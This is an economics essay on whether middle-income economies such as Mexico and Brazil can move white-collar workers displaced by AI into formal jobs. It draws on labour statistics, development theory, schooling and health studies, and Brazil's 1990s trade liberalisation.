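# Can Developing Economies Absorb Workers Displaced by AI from White-Collar Jobs?

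## The question: jobs lost, people seeking work and formal jobs created

Middle-income economies are those the World Bank classes as lower-middle or upper-middle income, including India, the Philippines, Brazil and Mexico. Their governments have long tried to get people into better work in much the same way. They school more children, keep them in better health, and count on registered employers to hire them when they grow up. Many of these jobs are in offices, such as accounts departments, banks, ministries and call centres. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a good part of this office work. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes AI moving within a few years from making predictions to generating content and then to carrying out complex tasks on its own.

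AI also arrived quickly. The World Bank estimates that electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's speed, because it sets website visits in middle-income countries against infrastructure in poorer ones. But a bank in São Paulo can try the software without waiting for a new grid. Office jobs could therefore disappear faster than schools, retraining courses and formal employers can absorb the people affected.

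### Formal and informal work

Formal employment is work that is officially registered, taxed, and covered by labour law and social insurance. Informal employment is work outside those rules. It includes street vendors and domestic workers paid in cash, but also bookkeepers whom legal companies employ without declaring them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, expected 2.1 billion people to hold informal jobs by 2026, according to a statement reposted by the trade site eTrade for all.

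Statistics offices define informal work slightly differently. Mexico's INEGI counts as informal anyone who works in an unregistered micro-business, farms for subsistence, or works without social security, even if the employer is a registered firm. By that definition, its *Encuesta Nacional de Ocupación y Empleo (ENOE)* (2026) found 33.1 million informal workers in the second quarter of 2026, or 55.1% of everyone with a job. Brazil's IBGE defines informality by job type in its *Pesquisa Nacional por Amostra de Domicílios Contínua* (2026). It includes employees and domestic workers without a signed work card (the document that registers an employee), employers and self-employed people without a business registration, and relatives who help in a family business. A self-employed Brazilian with a business registration therefore counts as formal, however small the business. Our World in Data cautions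 that the ILO figures it republishes in *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) may not be fully comparable across countries.

Even allowing for that, the two countries differ a good deal. About 45% of Mexican workers have formal jobs, compared with a majority in Brazil. Lameiras, Corseuil and Lima (2026), in *Desempenho recente do mercado de trabalho*, a bulletin from the government research institute Ipea, put Brazil's informal share at 37.3% in the first quarter of 2026, down from 38.9% two years before. Mexico's informal share rose by 0.3 points in the year to mid-2026 and then reached 55.7% in October, its highest level in a year, according to El Economista's *Mercado laboral crea 738,285 empleos en octubre, con informalidad como motor* (2026).

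The labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, is growing slowly in both countries.

| | Mexico, April to June 2026, from INEGI | Brazil, February to April 2026, from Lameiras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force | 61.7 million | 108.7 million |
| Change in the labour force over a year | +612,000 (1.0%) | +0.2% |
| People with jobs | 60.0 million | 102.3 million |
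| Informal share of jobs | 55.1% | 37.3% (January to March) |
| Change in formal employment over a year | about +105,000 (0.4%) | +1.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 2.7% | 5.8% |

The Mexican figure for formal employment is all workers minus informal workers in each year. Mexico added 599,000 workers, and 495,000 of them, about five in six, were informal. Brazil's record is better, but sources differ on how much. Lameiras and colleagues report that the labour ministry's payroll register shows 1.06 million net new private-sector jobs in the twelve months to April 2026, 35% fewer than in the previous twelve months. In the household survey, IBGE found no significant change over the year in the number of private employees with a signed work card, 39.4 million. Grupo AMANHÃ's *Desocupação fica em 5,2% no terceiro trimestre, segundo IBGE* (2026) gives the same number for the third quarter, with record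 numbers of employers and public employees. The 1.8% in the table covers all of these groups and registered self-employment, so it probably overstates the growth of ordinary salaried jobs in private firms.

Brazil and Mexico are also the easy cases for absorbing new jobseekers. Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026) estimate in *The Global Jobs Challenge*, a World Bank note, that about 1.2 billion young people will reach working age in developing economies by 2035. About 280 million of them live in South Asia, which includes India, and another 280 million in East Asia and the Pacific. Latin America and the Caribbean, together with developing Europe and Central Asia, account for only 165 million. The rate at which developing economies can grow without overheating has fallen from 6% a year in the 2000s to just over 4% in the 2020s.

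The World Bank expects current trends to produce only about 400 million jobs over the next 10 to 15 years for those 1.2 billion people. The shortage of jobs is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the 1.2 billion includes everyone aged 15 to 24, and many of them will be studying or will not want paid work. But the 400 million includes informal jobs, so the number of formal jobs must be lower. The ILO projected job growth of 0.5% in 2026 for upper-middle-income countries, which include Brazil and Mexico (UN News, 2026).

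### White-collar work, displacement and absorption

White-collar work is office and professional work that consists mainly of cognitive tasks such as writing, calculating, coding, keeping records and answering customers. Graduates do most of it, and offices cluster in large cities. Sector figures give only a rough idea of its size. INEGI, Mexico's statistics agency, counts 4.7 million people, 7.8% of those with jobs, in professional, financial and corporate services, which includes bank guards but leaves out accountants in car factories.

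Jobs that make up a small share of all employment can make up a much larger share of good jobs. In Brazil, according to Lameiras and colleagues, 20.8% of workers with a completed degree are informal, against 63.3% of those who finished only basic schooling. A degree greatly improves the odds of having a formal job, and for many graduates that job is at a desk.

Displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks because a machine now does them. Exposure is the extent to which AI could do or help with the tasks in a job. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* gives payroll clerks as an example of high exposure and roofers as an example of very low exposure. Software may take over a payroll clerk's work, but the clerk loses the job only if the employer cuts it. The software may instead make the clerk faster, or leave the clerk to spend the day on disputed payslips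 while it handles the rest.

Absorption means displaced workers and new entrants moving into other formal jobs, either directly or after more education. A laid-off clerk who starts selling lunches from her kitchen counts as employed in official statistics, but the formal economy has not absorbed her.

### Where a displaced office worker goes

In most rich countries, a clerk who loses her job can draw unemployment insurance while she looks for a similar one. The World Bank describes social insurance coverage in developing countries as generally low, but formal office workers are among the most likely to have some. For them, a lack of insurance may be a smaller problem than finding another formal job. In an economy that adds 105,000 formal jobs a year to a base of 27 million, a displaced clerk may search for a long time. When her savings or benefits run out, she can turn to informal work, which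 she can start without waiting for a vacancy or passing an interview.

Informal work usually pays less than formal work. Employees with a signed card earn roughly 3,300 reais a month on average, and those without one earn roughly 2,600, between a fifth and a quarter less. These levels are calculated from the changes in average pay that IBGE reports in reais and in percent. The raw gap does not show what a particular graduate would lose by moving to unregistered work, because unregistered employees have less schooling on average and some of the gap would exist even if they all held cards. It also leaves out the loss of paid leave, pension contributions and protection against dismissal.

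Very little of this need appear in the unemployment rate. Under IBGE's rules, a person who did one full hour of paid work in the survey week is employed. A claims assessor in Recife who loses a job at an insurance company and then drives for cash three evenings a week therefore does not add to Brazilian unemployment. Because informal work counts as employment, Mexico can have an unemployment rate of 2.7% and an informal share above 55%. For the same reason, Brazil's rate of 5.1% in the three months to October 2026, which equals the record low, is less reassuring than it sounds. *Com desemprego em 5,1%, renda em alta segura juros enquanto contratação esfria* (Oliveira, 2026) reports rising incomes alongside that rate, but also slower hiring. In the second quarter, unemployment was 5.4%, while IBGE's broader measure stood at 12.9%. The broader measure adds people who want more hours and people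 who would work but are not both searching and available.

People can also leave the labour force. The number of Mexicans who neither work nor look for work grew by 1.2 million in a year and passed 43 million, according to El Economista's *Inactividad laboral crece al doble que la Población Económicamente Activa* (2026), and specialists told the newspaper that this is partly why unemployment is low. Lameiras and colleagues calculate that Brazil's unemployment rate in April would have been 7.3% instead of 5.5% if as many people took part in the labour market as before the pandemic. Not all of these people have given up on finding work. In INEGI's second-quarter figures, the entire Mexican increase is made up of people who say they are not available for work, a group that includes students and pensioners. In Brazil, participation has fallen most among teenagers, some of whom a government programme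 now encourages to stay at school.

So a wave of office dismissals in a country like Mexico could barely change the headline unemployment rate. The effects would appear instead in the informal share of employment, in pay and hours, and in the number of people who stop looking for work. Other workers might also be affected. A graduate who loses an office job still has a degree, and may well take a receptionist's post that would otherwise have gone to someone who left school at 17. The formal economy has then absorbed the graduate, while the school-leaver does informal work such as selling lunches.

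### The test

Three annual numbers are enough to state the problem. Let D be the number of formal workers whom AI displaces in a year. Let N be the number of new seekers of formal work, and J the net number of new formal jobs that the economy would create before subtracting AI's losses. Formal jobs then grow by J − D. Displacement outpaces absorption when that growth is too small for the newcomers, that is, when J − D is less than N, or

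D + N > J.

The difference, D + N − J, is the number of people left without formal jobs that year. Those still looking join the next year's job seekers, so a modest yearly shortfall adds up to a large one over a decade.

D includes jobs that disappear without a dismissal, as when a bank doesn't replace a retiring clerk because software now does the work. J includes formal jobs that AI helps to create, for instance in a small firm that can now afford to export. Because J is net of jobs that close for other reasons, N must also be net: young people entering the labour force minus older people retiring. Growth in the labour force is a usable but rough estimate of N. It includes some newcomers who would rather work for themselves, and it leaves out informal workers who would take a formal job, including many of Mexico's 33 million.

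The inequality holds almost by definition, even with D at zero, in a country where N is already larger than J, as it seems to be in Mexico. Any displacement there "outpaces absorption", so it is more useful to measure how much D widens the existing gap.

A country can create enough formal jobs in total and still not absorb its displaced workers, because the jobs may not match their skills or be near their homes. Suppose a country creates 300,000 formal jobs a year and has 250,000 new job seekers, and AI displaces 40,000 insurance clerks in the capital. That makes 290,000 people looking for work, so the country passes the test. But suppose two-thirds of the new jobs are in construction and beach hotels. The clerks could retrain for construction or move to the coast, but most will not, at least not soon, and a 50-year-old clerk with a mortgage and a parent to look after may never do so. Passing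 the test is therefore only weak evidence that a country can absorb its displaced workers. Failing it is more conclusive, because if there are too few formal jobs, some people will not get one even if skills and locations match perfectly.

The mix of new jobs varies a great deal between countries. In the year to mid-2026, by INEGI's count, Mexico gained 222,000 workers in construction and 211,000 in restaurants and hotels, while professional, financial and corporate services lost 160,000. INEGI gives no cause for that loss, and one year's change in a household survey is poor evidence of AI's effects. But a Mexican office worker who needed a new job that year faced a shrinking sector and would have found the openings in construction, restaurants and hotels. In Brazil, Lameiras and colleagues found the largest gains in the year to early 2026 in health and education, with 667,000 more workers,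 and in services to businesses, with 405,000, while manufacturing shrank by 2.4%. Those growing sectors would have been much closer to a displaced clerk's previous work.

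## What investment in schooling and health was expected to do, and what it did

Since the 1950s, governments have expected J, the number of new formal jobs, to grow, for two reasons that economists proposed at about that time. Modern firms would reinvest their profits and keep hiring until they ran out of spare workers. Workers with more schooling and better health would also produce more, so firms would want more of them. If both expectations are right, a country that loses clerical jobs to AI can send people back to education and rely on employers to hire them afterwards.

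### Surplus workers and modern firms

The argument about profits and hiring comes from the economist W. Arthur Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), which divided a poor country's economy in two. The capitalist sector, which may be private or state-owned, uses machines and buildings and hires people to work with them. Everyone else, including peasant farmers, casual dockworkers, servants and market traders, belongs to the subsistence sector. Lewis thought this sector was so overcrowded that many people in it added almost nothing to output. He believed half the casual workers could leave and the rest would do the same work. He saw the same overstaffing in offices, where firms kept "messengers" who mostly sat outside doors.

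A modern firm in such a country has to pay somewhat more than people can earn elsewhere, a gap Lewis put at 30% or more. But because so many people want a job at that wage, the firm can expand without raising it. The firm keeps the gains as profit and invests part of the profit in new equipment, which makes it worthwhile to hire more people, and profits rise again. Wages rise generally only when the surplus workers run out. Lewis saw the central problem of development as how a country that saves 4 or 5% of its national income comes to save 12 to 15%. His answer was that savings come from profits, and profits take a growing share of income.

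Lewis considered a shortage of electricians or administrators only a "quasi-bottleneck", because once there was capital to invest, firms or the government would soon train the people they needed. In his account, schooling follows the demand for skills. Whether a new technique saved labour or capital made no difference to his diagram, since both raised profits and therefore later hiring. He rejected Marx's argument that machinery would keep adding to the unemployed "on empirical grounds", because investment had reduced their number in the past.

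That is a generalisation from history, and it depends on where the profits go. Lewis, following Ricardo, accepted that employment grows more slowly if capitalists consume their profits instead of investing them. Suppose a bank in Manila replaces 200 clerks with software from a foreign supplier. Part of the saving leaves the country as licence fees. The bank may pay some of the rest to shareholders and invest the remainder in more software. Lewis's mechanism creates jobs for Filipino clerks only to the extent that someone spends the saving on something that needs local workers.

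A Phenomenal World essay (2026) argues that labour has gone from scarce to truly unlimited, the opposite of Lewis's story, because capitalist economies keep producing more people than they need as workers. The World Bank's projection of 400 million jobs for 1.2 billion young people looks more like a growing surplus than a shrinking one. But much of that surplus comes from falling death rates, which Lewis expected to swell the labour force for some decades before birth rates fell.

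### Schooling and health as investments

Lewis treated surplus workers as more or less interchangeable, but workers differ in their human capital, the knowledge, skills and health that make people productive. Theodore Schultz argued in 1962 that most differences in earnings reflect how much people, their families and their governments have invested in schooling, health, training, looking for work and moving to where the jobs are. Becker worked out the theory in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), published in the same volume. A year at school costs fees and a year's lost wages, and it returns higher earnings for decades. Medical care and even vitamins are investments in the same sense.

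Becker also asked who would pay for training. If a firm teaches a machinist something useful in every factory, it has to raise the machinist's wage to match what other factories would now offer, so it gets nothing back. Firms will therefore provide general training only if the trainees bear the cost, usually by accepting low pay while they learn. A firm may well pay for training that is useful only inside that firm. An insurance clerk has both kinds of skill. Her knowledge of her employer's claims system is worth little once she leaves. She could take her general skills, such as writing and arithmetic, to another employer, but AI is now good at them.

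### Skills in the growth equation

Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, added human capital to the standard growth model, which Robert Solow had published in 1956. Their equation is

Y = K^a H^b (AL)^(1−a−b).

Y is a country's output, K is its physical capital, such as machines, roads and buildings, and H is its human capital. L is the number of workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more effective. The exponents a and b are the percentages by which output rises when K or H rises by 1%. The model assumes that employers pay for each input according to what an extra unit of it produces, so a and b are also shares of national income. Owners of physical capital receive about a third of that income, so a is about one third. Mankiw and colleagues estimated b from the American minimum wage, which is roughly what labour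 without human capital earns. It had averaged 30 to 50% of the average manufacturing wage, so perhaps 50 to 70% of all pay was a return to human capital. Since pay makes up the other two thirds of income, b is between about a third and a half.

Suppose a and b are both one third and a country increases its human capital by 10%, with nothing else changing. Output rises by about 3%. Each unit of human capital earns b × Y/H, which falls by about 6% because H has grown faster than Y. The part of pay that doesn't depend on skill rises by about 3%. So even when schooling builds skills as intended, the equation predicts that more of it raises output but lowers the reward for skill. If physical capital also grows by 10%, that reward falls by only about 3%.

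The predicted long-run gain is larger, because a richer country invests more in everything. With the same exponents, a country that permanently raises the share of income it invests in human capital by a tenth, say from 10% to 11%, ends up with about 10% more income per person. Using plausible values for population growth, technical progress and depreciation, Mankiw and colleagues calculated that an economy takes about 35 years to cover half the distance to its new income level.

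The equation also assumes that demand for skills will follow supply. It treats all the skill people have, H, as skill in use, so the model has no vacancies and no unemployed graduates. In the model, if more accountants graduate, their pay falls until firms have hired them all. In practice, a firm with no more accounts to do may not hire another accountant at any legal wage. Let u be the share of human capital that employers put to work, so that output depends on uH. The growth model in effect fixes u at 1. If schooling raises H by 10% while u falls from 80% to 72%, employers use slightly less skill than before, and the extra schooling has added nothing to output. AI could break the model's assumption by lowering u among people who already have the skills.

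### What comparisons between countries found

Mankiw and colleagues tested the equation on 98 countries, comparing income per working-age person in 1985 with investment, population growth and schooling since 1960. Without human capital, the model could explain more than half of the differences in income, but only if owners of physical capital received about 60% of income, nearly twice their actual share. With schooling added, the implied shares were 31% for physical capital and 28% for human capital, and the model explained almost 80% of the differences. It explained only about a quarter of the differences among 22 rich countries.

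A good fit does not prove that schooling made countries rich, because countries that become rich for other reasons also send more of their children to secondary school. The estimates simply assume that this does not happen. They also measure human capital crudely, as the share of working-age people in secondary school, which leaves out primary schools, universities, health and the quality of teaching. Bernanke and Gürkaynak retested the model in *Is Growth Exogenous?* and found that countries investing more in physical capital kept growing faster in the long run, which contradicts the Solow model. The pattern for human capital was similar but weaker. These results are stronger evidence against the model than against schooling's contribution to growth.

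*Where Has All the Education Gone?* (Pritchett, 2001) compared changes instead of levels and reached a more awkward result: output per worker had not grown faster in countries where workers had gained more schooling. Many developing countries had sent far more children to school since 1960 without any visible effect on growth. Pritchett stressed that this was an average and that the effect of education varied a great deal between countries. He offered three explanations for the disappointing cases.

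- Bad institutions may have rewarded educated people for work that did nothing for output, for instance by paying them well to hand out permits or win favours from officials.
- The supply of educated workers may have grown while demand for them stood still, so that the return to education fell quickly.
- Schools may have been so poor that years in class produced few skills.

If the problem is poor schools, a country should fix them, and retraining displaced clerks could work if the courses are good. If the problem is stagnant demand, better courses would produce better-trained people who still can't find formal work. Krueger and Lindahl (2001) gave a more mundane explanation for Pritchett's result in *Education for Growth*. Cross-country data on schooling contain a lot of error, which matters much more when measuring changes over time, so a real effect could easily fail to show up in the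 data. The absence of a correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

Independent evidence also suggests that many schools teach poorly. Pritchett (2020), writing for RISE, a research programme on education systems, concluded that children in many countries learn too little per year of school and leave badly prepared for adult life, and that learning improves only slowly on average. Hanushek and Woessmann (2012), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, replaced years of schooling with scores on international tests for 50 countries. Countries whose scores were one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster between 1960 and 2000, and once test scores were included, years of schooling made no detectable difference. Over 40 years, an extra two points of annual growth makes income more than twice as high as it would otherwise be. A standard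 deviation is a large gap, though, roughly the difference between the average scores of 15-year-olds in Brazil and in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on the 2022 PISA mathematics test.

The objection is again about causation. Many of the tests took place late in the period, when fast-growing countries could already afford better schools, and a competent government may produce both good schools and growth. Komatsu and Rappleye (2017), in *A New Global Policy Regime Founded on Invalid Statistics?*, found a much weaker relationship when they compared test scores with growth in later years. Hanushek and Woessmann have some good replies, one of which uses immigrants in the United States. Immigrants who went to school in a high-scoring home country earn more, while the home country's scores make little difference to the earnings of those who went to American schools. This is fairly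 strong evidence that schools produce skills American employers pay for, but the United States has a great many formal employers, so it does not show that someone with the same skills would find a formal job in Lima.

### Indonesia's new schools

Better evidence on causes comes from places where a government expanded schooling suddenly and unevenly. Between 1973 and 1978 Indonesia used oil money to build 61,807 primary schools, about two for every 1,000 children, at a cost of 1.5% of its 1973 GDP. Enrolment among children aged 7 to 12 rose from 69% to 83%. To estimate the program's effects, Duflo (2001), in *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*, used the fact that some districts got many more schools than others and that the schools came too late for children who were already 12 in 1974.

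Duflo compared men who had been 2 to 6 years old in 1974 with men who had been 12 to 17. In districts that got more schools, the younger group had 0.47 years more schooling than the older one. In districts that got fewer, the gap was 0.36 years. The difference of about 0.12 years is a first estimate of the extra schools' effect, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In fuller regressions, each new school per 1,000 children added an estimated 0.12 to 0.19 years of schooling and raised wages by an estimated 1.5 to 2.7%. Dividing the wage effect by the schooling effect suggests that a year of schooling raised wages by 6.8 to 10.6%. As a check, Duflo ran the same comparison on two groups who were both too old to benefit and found almost no difference between districts.

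*Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille 2015) points out that the division can give a misleading estimate. Schooling rose nearly as much in the districts with fewer new schools, so the method works only if a year of schooling raises wages by the same percentage in both groups of districts. Suppose it raised them by 6% in the districts with more new schools and 8% in the others, which were already better educated. The extra schooling would then raise wages by about 2.8% and 2.9%, and the method would give a return of roughly zero even though schooling raised wages in both groups.

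Roodman (2022), in a comment on the paper, checked the original government records and found transcription errors affecting about 10% of districts. After Roodman corrected them, allowed for shocks shared by people in the same district, and varied two unexplained choices in the regressions, the headline estimates largely faded. Still, the share of boys finishing primary school began rising faster where the government built more schools, at the time one would expect, and the estimates for wages and formal employment are almost always positive, though many are imprecise. Roodman still thinks the best explanation is that the schools increased schooling, which raised wages, but with less confidence than before and without a precise figure for the return.

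Akresh, Halim and Kleemans (2018), in *Long-term and Intergenerational Effects of Education*, followed the same generation up to 2016 and found that men from districts with more new schools were more likely to be formal workers. This is good evidence that formal employers absorbed these men, but the process was slow. The youngest children in Duflo's comparison were 2 in 1974 and in their early twenties in 1995, when the government survey Duflo used recorded their wages.

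The new schools also lowered the wages of older workers. Duflo's first study could not detect a nationwide fall in the value of education, because it would be the same in every district. *The Medium Run Effects of Educational Expansion* (Duflo 2002) therefore looked at men who were too old to attend the new schools but worked alongside those who had. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of primary-school graduates in the labour force cut these older men's wages by 3.8 to 10% and raised their participation in formal work by 4 to 7%. Duflo concluded that physical capital had not kept up with the growth in human capital.

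In the growth equation, H had grown faster than K. Indonesia's formal sector employed more people but paid less, because each worker had less equipment. This is partly encouraging for a country facing AI, because it shows that J can respond when the supply of educated workers rises. But wages fell for the workers already in the sector. Indonesian wages were free to fall. Where a minimum wage or union agreement keeps formal pay from falling, the same influx could leave people without formal jobs instead.

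### India's primary schools

In the 1990s the Indian government began giving extra money for primary education to districts where female literacy was below the national average. Districts just below that line got the money and districts just above it usually did not, though they were otherwise much alike. Khanna (2023), in *Large-Scale Education Reform in General Equilibrium*, compared the two groups and estimated that each year of education raised earnings by 13.4%, and that changes across the whole labour market, known as general equilibrium effects, held the return down by 6.6 percentage points. Khanna explains in an article for the policy website Ideas for India that each person gained less because other people were getting more education too. As more people become skilled, employers can pay skilled workers less, while workers without schooling become scarcer and can ask for more, so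 the wage gap between them, the skill premium, narrows.

Roodman (2023), in a comment also called *Large-Scale Education Reform in General Equilibrium*, found that Khanna's data lacked four districts close to the literacy line. Restoring them cut the estimated effects on schooling and wages by 57% and 63%. With a different choice of comparison districts and a more cautious measure of uncertainty, the effects could not be distinguished from zero. Khanna published a response the next month, and the size of the effect remains in dispute, so the 6.6-point figure deserves little weight. A fall in the skill premium as education spreads is still plausible, because the growth equation implies one and the Indonesian data show something close to it.

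When schooling narrows the wage gap between educated and uneducated workers, it can help people who never went to school by making their labour scarcer. AI could narrow the same gap by reducing what employers will pay for office skills, without raising labourers' wages.

### Health

Health should work in the same way as schooling, and it seemed to in the American South. Around 1910 about 40% of school-age children there had hookworm, a gut parasite that causes anaemia and tiredness. A campaign paid for by John D. Rockefeller then treated people across eleven states. *Disease and Development* (Bleakley, 2007) compared areas that had a lot of hookworm before the campaign with areas that had little. School enrolment, attendance and literacy rose faster in the areas that had more, and children who grew up there after the campaign earned considerably more as adults. People who were already adults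 at the time showed no comparable gains, as one would expect if the benefit came from healthier children learning more.

Roodman reanalysed this study too, in 2018, with more census data. The campaign clearly reduced hookworm, but the badly affected areas had been catching up for decades before it and continued at a similar pace afterwards, so it's now uncertain whether the campaign raised incomes by much.

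Even if better health raises each person's earnings, a country may not become richer per head. In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) studied the spread of penicillin, other new drugs, vaccines and DDT from the 1940s. These cut deaths most in countries where infectious diseases had killed the most people, so the study could separate gains in life expectancy due to outside medical discoveries from gains due to local prosperity. A 1% increase in life expectancy raised population by about 1.7 to 2% but total output by much less. Acemoglu and Johnson found no sign that income per person had risen.

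As in the growth model, the explanation is that more people have to share the same land and capital. Better health also raises N, the number of people seeking formal work, about 15 to 20 years after it saves children's lives, but it does not itself create jobs for them.

Bloom, Canning and Fink (2014), in *Disease and Development Revisited*, objected that the countries whose health improved most had the worst health in 1940, and that poor initial health may itself slow growth for decades. If so, the original study attributed slow growth to medical progress when earlier illness had caused it. When they allowed for starting conditions, the finding that better health does not raise income no longer held. Acemoglu and Johnson responded by using life expectancy in 1900 to account for the delayed effects of poor health, and by trying other estimates, including one based on studies of individuals.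 They still found no positive effect on income per person.

The data can barely settle this disagreement, because a country's health in 1940 and its later health gains are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. Acemoglu and Johnson's answer is fairly strong on the narrow question of what happened to incomes in the decades after 1940. Neither side doubts that the new medicines saved many lives, which was a good reason to provide them whatever happened to income per head.

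### Leaving the farm

Most of the people schools were meant to help had parents who farmed, and schooling did help move them into other work. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, found that nearly half of the worldwide fall in farm employment during the 20th century came from new generations entering other work rather than from farmers changing jobs. They used education reforms to show that schooling was a large part of the reason. By their estimate, growing human capital accounts for about 40% of the fall if prices stay the same, and about half that once prices and wages adjust, since farm work pays better when fewer people want to do it.

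*Human Capital and Structural Transformation* (Karachiwalla and Palloni 2019) found that men from Indonesian districts with more new schools were less likely to be farm workers and more likely to work in other sectors, particularly industry. These men started work when Indonesian factories were expanding quickly. In countries where manufacturing's share of jobs has stopped growing early, educated young people may still leave farming but end up in small-scale trading in town, such as selling phone cards.

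If employment shifts between sectors mainly because young people start work in different ones from their parents, an economy can adapt well over 30 years and still do little for a displaced 45-year-old clerk who needs a new occupation this year. Young people who have not yet chosen a course of study could avoid clerical work if they find out in time that it is disappearing.

### Gains with and without a formal employer

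Some returns to schooling, such as higher wages, depend on formal employers, and most of the figures above measure only wages. In Duflo's Indonesian survey, about 61,000 of 153,000 men worked for a wage. The other 60% were mostly farmers, traders and other self-employed people, and the wage estimates leave out whatever schooling did for them. Legal benefits also come only with a formal job, and so does most of the income tax and social insurance money that governments could spend on more schools. AI puts these gains at risk if it removes office jobs faster than employers create others.

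Other gains don't depend on having a job. A child who survives measles benefits whether or not she ever earns a wage, and a mother who can read a medicine label can give the right dose. T. Paul Schultz, reviewing research on investment in women and men, found that women's schooling and health affect mortality and the number of children they have, as well as their earnings.

Schooling probably helps farmers much more when they have new methods to try. Foster and Rosenzweig (1996), in *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments*, found that primary schooling became more valuable to Indian farmers where high-yielding seeds arrived, because educated farmers got better results from them. Huffman and Orazem (2004), in *The Role of Agriculture and Human Capital in Economic Growth*, also stress new farm technology, which raises food production per person and allows people to move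 to cities.

Small businesses lie in between. A shopkeeper who can keep accounts, compare suppliers' prices and write to customers will usually do better than one who cannot, and AI tools may well help her do all three. But her sales depend on how much her neighbours can spend. If 500 former bank employees in one city set up as freelance bookkeepers, many of them will take clients from each other, much as Lewis's market traders did. They will still have their skills, and some may earn a decent living, but fewer of them will pay into a pension.

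## What happened to formal workers in past shocks: trade opening and early deindustrialisation

Middle-income countries have lost large numbers of formal jobs before, and Brazil kept unusually good records of what happened to the workers. The country protected its factories with high tariffs and bans on many imports until March 1990, when the new government of Fernando Collor lifted the bans without warning and at first replaced them with tariffs that gave about the same protection. By 1995 the average tariff had fallen from 30.5% to 12.8%. Makers of clothing and rubber goods lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farms and mines lost very little. Tariffs then stayed roughly stable, so economists can track the effects of a single shock for many years after it ended.

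### Brazil's tariff cuts

Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, compared regions that the cuts hit hard with regions that they barely touched. A region's exposure depended on what it made. Colatina, a city in Espírito Santo, had many workers in clothing and food processing, whereas Paranatinga in Mato Grosso produced farm goods and timber, whose tariffs fell much less. The measure of exposure for a region is

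RTR = Σ wᵢ × [fall in ln(1 + tariffᵢ) from 1990 to 1995],

where RTR stands for "regional tariff reduction" and the sum runs over industries i that compete with imports. The weight wᵢ is the industry's share of the region's workers in such industries, adjusted to count industries more heavily if wages are a large part of their costs. Suppose half of these workers make shoes, whose tariff falls from 50% to 20%, and half grow soya, whose tariff doesn't change. Ignoring the adjustment, RTR is 0.5 × ln(1.5/1.2), or about 11 percentage points. That would put the region among the hardest-hit tenth in Brazil. The least affected tenth had cuts of 0.2 points or less, so the results below describe the gap between two regions whose cuts differed by 10 points.

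The government seems unlikely to have cut tariffs most for industries that were already failing, which would have made an older decline look like an effect of the cuts. The size of each cut depended almost entirely on how high the tariff had been, and the pattern of high and low tariffs dated from 1957. The comparisons also account for how each region was doing before 1990.

*Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) follows 585,078 people aged 25 to 44 who had formal jobs in farming, mining or manufacturing in December 1989. It uses the labour ministry's payroll register, which covers nearly everyone with a signed work card. Between 1990 and 2010, a worker from a harder-hit region spent 9.9 fewer months in formal jobs than a similar worker from a less affected region, and lost formal pay worth 1.8 years of earlier earnings. The true loss of income was smaller,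 since the register does not record informal earnings.

Workers in the sample were in their prime working years and held formal jobs when the study began, yet on average they spent only 125 of the next 252 months (21 years) in formal work. The shock reduced this already low total by about 8%.

### Why the losses grew

In Brazil, regional losses from trade opening grew over time, although economists had expected such losses to fade as people left, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. In a 2014 draft of the study, *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, they estimated that by 2000 formal employment in the less affected region had pulled ahead by about 32%, and the gap kept widening until the mid-2000s.

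Their explanation is that capital leaves slowly. When cheaper imports arrive, a shoe factory runs its machines until they wear out, and the owner then invests somewhere else. Each machine that nobody replaces makes the remaining workers less productive, so wages and hiring fall again. Firms also lose the benefits of being near suppliers, customers and skilled workers as their neighbours close. The finding held when the economists allowed for later shocks, including the devaluations of 1999 and 2002, privatisation and the rise in commodity prices.

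In Brazil's harder-hit regions, job losses in the early 1990s were followed by years of weaker hiring, so a large number of lost jobs (D) also lowered the number of new formal jobs (J). The test D + N > J treats D and J as separate numbers, so it could be too optimistic if J is taken from the years before a shock.

The regional gap in formal jobs is also much larger than the 8% that existing workers lost. The two figures come from different methods and cover different people, but the contrast suggests that many of the missing jobs would have gone to school-leavers or people moving in from elsewhere.

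### Out of work first, informal later

The payroll register doesn't show whether someone without a formal job is unemployed, retired or working informally, so Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used the censuses of 1991, 2000 and 2010.

| Harder-hit region compared with a less affected one | By 2000 | By 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average formal earnings | about 5% lower | about 16% lower |
| Share of working-age people without work | 3.0 points higher | no detectable difference |
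| Share of working-age people in informal work | higher, by somewhat less than 3 points | 5.3 points higher |
| Average informal earnings | about 4% lower | no detectable difference |

Many people thus spent years without work and eventually settled for informal jobs. Informal work grew mostly among employees in the first decade and mostly among the self-employed in the second. The censuses don't follow the same people, so the move from unemployment to informal work is an inference, but a reasonable one. The pattern holds for people born in the same years, and in other Brazilian data the unemployed move into informal jobs four to five times as often as into formal ones.

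Informal pay fell at first but had recovered by 2010. This is still a puzzle, because pay should have stayed low if displaced workers crowded into informal work.

Two other findings are relevant to office workers. People with a high-school diploma lost a lot of formal work, as did those without one, so schooling at that level did not protect them from a shrinking local economy. Workers in local services also lost formal work, 5.7 months over the two decades, even though their employers faced no foreign competition. This was partly because the factory jobs they would normally have moved into had disappeared.

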